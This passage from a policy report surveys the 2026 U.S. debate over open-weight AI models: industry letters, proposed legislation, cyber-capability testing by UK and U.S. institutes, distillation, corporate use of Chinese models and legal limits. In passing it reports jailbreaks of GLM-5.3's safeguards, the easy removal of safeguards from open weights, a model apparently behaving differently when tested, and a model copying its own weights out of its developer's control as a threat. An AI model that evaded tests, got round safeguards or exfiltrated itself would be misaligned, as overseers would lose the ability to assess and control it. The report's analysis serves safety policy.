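Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gives the count of 32 and already lists OpenAI. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* dates OpenAI's and Google's signatures to that Saturday. The last figure comes from Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In its own statement, published on the Monday, Anthropic opposed a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

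The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argued that depending on a few closed models is also risky, since a breach or hidden flaw in one could affect everyone who relies on it. They asked policymakers to expand access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

OpenAI could sign this so soon after Axios' report because the letter committed nobody to publishing a model. It ruled out only "premature" restrictions and did not define the word. The signatories also had business reasons to sign. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips, and that Microsoft and Palantir, a defence contractor, had been promoting open models as a way for customers to cut costs. As with Meta, these interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is weak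 evidence about safety because most of the signatories would gain from cheaper models and few would suffer the consequences of a dangerous release.

### A bill and a bargain

The administration's decision in August 2026 to exempt open models from its voluntary testing also helped the developers of those models, at no cost to the budget. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, then introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it five days later.

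The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department identify what stops people from using American open models, work with companies and startups to remove those barriers, and publish a comparison of the cost, capabilities and adoption of American models and those of foreign adversaries. The department would also assess the foreign models for censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons of mass destruction. *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, mentions no money for building models. The comparison would be useful because it would show whether American models are losing on price, quality or something else. But it is odd to examine only the foreign models for dangerous abilities, since safeguards can be removed just as easily from American open models.

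In October, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer made a more ambitious proposal in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a paper for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. The large labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats without being accused of colluding. The paper proposes granting it to labs that promise to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

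They believe developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular, which makes it hard to plan a product around them. A regular schedule would fix that. The proposal leaves the choice to developers, since no lab has to claim the safe harbour, but unlike the Action Plan it gives them a reason to choose openness. It also includes the testing before release that supporters of limits favour. Its main weakness is that a lab might value its secrets more than the legal protection, and then nothing would change. Its effect would also depend heavily on how old or weak a model could be and still count as "capable".

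### Encouragement without money

The most damaging objection to promotion so far is that it has not produced the leading American open models that the Action Plan called for. In November 2025 The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, counted about as many labs releasing good open models in the US as in China, roughly 20, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the US still had no open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. The report's first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans have urged Trump to back cheap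 American models.

Supporters can fairly answer that sixteen months is a short time to train a leading model from scratch, especially for a new organisation. But the problem is mainly commercial, so time alone probably won't solve it, and a supportive environment does not make up for it. Lambert wrote in 2025 that there were few American open models because companies gained little business value from releasing them. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that developers of closed models have a strong incentive to keep investing because they control how people use them. Chinese developers of open models face the same commercial problem, but the House committees found that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them carry heavy losses.

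Money would matter most at the training stage. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can offer it, and Gupta and his co-authors point out that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. An American open model that ran as efficiently as a Chinese one could therefore be about as cheap to use. But whoever pays to train it can't charge for exclusive access afterwards. The government could cover the training cost through grants or by promising to buy services built on the model, and NTIA left room for subsidies in 2024. Either would be expensive, and a grant like Ai2's would have to be several times larger to pay for even one frontier model.

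The objection also weakens some arguments for openness more than others. A hospital can keep its records private by running a Chinese model on its own computers, and a researcher can study DeepSeek's weights as closely as Meta's. Startups get cheap models either way. Only the argument about American influence and values, which the administration added in 2025, depends on the leading open models being American.

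## The case for limits, and the evidence on risk since 2024

In 2024 the groups that wanted limits were mostly worried about future models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from very capable AI, thought the systems of the time were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. But MIRI (2024) wanted NTIA to set a precedent that developers would publish the weights of stronger systems only if they could be confident that this would not cause significant harm.

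### Stopping dangerous models before release

The argument for limits starts with the weakness of testing. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. They cannot rule out an ability afterwards either, because users keep finding prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods that get more out of the same weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release has to cover everything other people might later get the model to do. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and MIRI saw an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

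MIRI proposed a test for the risk of misuse. Evaluators, including outsiders, would try to get the model's help with dangerous tasks, using every feasible enhancement. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had drawn out the model's full ability, it might count as safe to publish. MIRI had no comparable test for harm a model causes on its own, for example by copying its weights to a computer its developer does not control. It thought the major developers might eventually learn to contain such a model, but that smaller groups with the same weights probably would not.

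The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, took much the same position. CAIP's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, which overlaps with NTIA's monitoring programme. It also recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, which NTIA declined to do.

MIRI accepted that open weights help safety research, but suggested that the government instead give researchers limited access to the internals of powerful models. Its case is weakest on the standard of proof. If nobody can currently show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, no developer can be confident about a strong model, and the rule becomes a ban on releasing the weights of any model that isn't obviously weak. MIRI did not say how capable such a model would be, and it doubted that a fixed computing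 threshold could identify one for long, because the computing needed to train an equally capable model was halving about every eight months.

### Testing and delay

OpenAI (2024) also worried that releases are irreversible, but it proposed a softer rule. It recalled that in 2019 it had published a small version of GPT-2 first and the full model later, after seeing no significant misuse. For newer models, it favoured testing against risk thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework rates models low, medium, high or critical in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons, and OpenAI does not deploy a model rated high or critical unless safeguards reduce the risk to medium. OpenAI said tests of open models should include modified versions, because users can remove the safeguards and retrain the models.

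OpenAI wanted such tests only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build. It assumed that today's most advanced abilities would eventually spread regardless of what any one developer did. If a model proved dangerous, its developer could delay wide release while operators of critical infrastructure prepared, much as security researchers hold back news of a software flaw until the vendor has fixed it. OpenAI mainly wanted time for such preparation, whereas MIRI wanted some weights never to be released. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would benefit from rules that slow open competitors, though it proposed the same tests for models released through an API.

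The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more concerned about rival states. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, weighed the same two effects as NTIA. Rivals can download models that chip controls would keep them from training, but they may then do less to build their own. A government with a private collection of software exploits could also fine-tune an open model on them, giving it abilities that the original developer's tests would not reveal. Withers therefore suggested encouraging the spread of models near or slightly ahead of Chinese ones, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced models, for as long as the American lead lasted.

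### How far open models trail

Both groups tried to estimate how long policymakers would have to act before open models caught up with the leading closed ones. MIRI noted that Mixtral 8x7B, released 21 months after GPT-3.5, roughly matched it, and guessed that the lag was about two years. Withers expected the lag to grow as training costs passed $1 billion and leading labs became more secretive, but it has shrunk, at least in cyber skills.

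The clearest measurement is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The two open models in the study matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testers gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some a technical non-expert could solve to some that need more than ten years' experience. They also had models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to break through, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

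American testers found similar gaps. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, released it that June. Each gap below is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matched it.

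| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | UK short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
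| GLM-5.2 | US tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

The open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, so a developer much smaller than OpenAI can now lead in open models. OpenAI's proposed cost threshold for testing might not cover such a developer.

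A gap measured in months can hide a large difference in ability, because progress is uneven. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% and GLM-5.2 at 21%. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

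In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the next major open model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the best closed models. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved for about half the flaws.

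Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular saw a similar improvement. GLM-5.2 finished none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

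These tests probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company, because the British test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them.

### Safeguards and actual harm

Supporters of openness can no longer argue as strongly as in 2024 that closed models are easy to jailbreak too. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop exploits when the request did not sound malicious. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove the remaining safeguards.

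Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2024 Withers attributed models' lack of sophisticated hacking skills partly to a shortage of public training data, such as exploits and accounts of how people develop them. This suggests that leaving such material out of training could help. But a well-resourced attacker could still add it through fine-tuning, and Withers raised this concern about states with private collections of exploits.

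The evidence on biology is less worrying so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory that tested whether AI models helped 153 novices complete a core set of biology tasks. The trial found no significant difference, which supports NTIA's suspicion that practical skill is a bigger obstacle than information. But a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and it did not cover trained biologists or the stronger models released since. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models, and in more detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct.

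In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Committee on Homeland Security, citing public reports, wrote that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is the kind of real-world evidence that NTIA found lacking in 2024. It does not establish the marginal risk of open models, since the attacker might have succeeded with a closed model or older tools, but it suggests that criminals do not need the best model when their targets are poorly defended.

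### From American releases to Chinese models

Every open-weight model in these tests is Chinese. In 2024, Withers worried about Chinese labs using American open models. By 2026, policymakers in Washington were more worried about how Chinese labs built their own models and how many American companies used them.

The first complaint concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI concluded in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026 that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American frontier models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The House committees say the developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do it.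 Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 "may be" an illegal distillation of two American models, though they had not established this.

It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that it was one factor among several. If it is a large factor, restrictions on publishing weights leave an important route open, because developers can use a closed model's answers to help train an open competitor. Checking who holds API accounts and detecting users who collect outputs in bulk could then do more to lengthen the gap than any rule about open weights.

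The complaint about American use led to a joint report from two House committees on 20 November. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) traces the inquiry to letters sent that April. The committees studied three companies:

- Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day.
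- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to more than trivial use. It said that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

The part of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed does not accuse any of the three of breaking the law. Airbnb says that most of its AI runs on American models, and that approved American providers host the few Chinese ones and keep its data separate.

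The committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy of Qwen on an American server or read the data that passes through it, and DoorDash's answer suggests that most uses would be easy to replace. The committees' argument about hidden behaviour is stronger. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which ordinary tests could easily miss. Dependence could also grow if Chinese developers stop publishing their newest models or charge more for using them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

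The committees made 12 recommendations. The main ones include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The Department of Homeland Security already took a smaller step of this kind in October, when it banned DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

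The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure for private companies. It would require them to say on their websites if they use Chinese models, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from 18 November. Officials hope this would discourage use without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was not clear whether the idea had much support. Customers would learn where a model came from, but that is a poor guide to whether the company runs it safely.

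These measures may protect American companies from flaws in Chinese models, but they do little about the danger that MIRI and CAIP described, because they do not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3.

### What the law can reach

In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The exemption followed a general principle that American export law usually does not cover technology its owner has already made public, but it seems backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

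Export controls can still apply before a model's weights are published. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Khawam thinks export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only if they act at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are unpublished weights and the chips needed to train new models. Controls on particular companies have clear limits. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 even though it was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell it.

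A rule against publishing American weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts are also especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. But people don't write weights by hand and, as Withers noted, cannot read them, so the government could argue that it was regulating what the weights do rather than what they express. That argument succeeded in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that bypassed DVD copy protection.

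Neither case involved an AI model, so the outcome is hard to predict. A narrow rule backed by tests showing a specific danger would probably have a better chance in court than a broad ban. Limits on what the government buys and runs carry less legal risk, which may be one reason the House committees relied on them.

### Limits while China publishes

The main objection to limits is that Chinese developers will keep releasing open models regardless of US policy. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that banning American open models would leave the world with less safe Chinese ones. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery. He also thinks China would be more willing to agree on safety rules if both countries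 had frontier open models subject to them.

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of this reply. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, it would have given everyone an ability that no open model came close to until GLM-5.3, about five months later. Anthropic instead gave early access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Holding back the weights therefore gave defenders useful time, even though a Chinese developer eventually caught up. In June, after GLM-5.2 came out, Uren (2026) declared in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the question of restricting such models was settled. This was premature given GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, but GLM-5.3 made his point much stronger.

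Anthropic held back voluntarily, however, and the leading American labs do not release the weights of their best models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. A legal limit set at the frontier would therefore stop few American releases today. It would matter mainly if a leading lab changed its policy or an American open developer caught up. A stricter limit, set at the level of existing Chinese models, would harm American developers more and reduce the danger much less.

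Withers' compromise, which would allow open models slightly more capable than China's, avoids that damage, but its threshold rises whenever China releases a more capable model. By autumn 2026 it would have allowed an American open model that could build complete exploits on its own. Anyone who thinks such a model is too dangerous to publish would need a fixed threshold, and would have to accept that Chinese models might cross it first.

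Chinese developers' behaviour could also change. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Zhipu used the two-week delay for safety tests with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a staged release, though a very short one. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would make American limits more effective.
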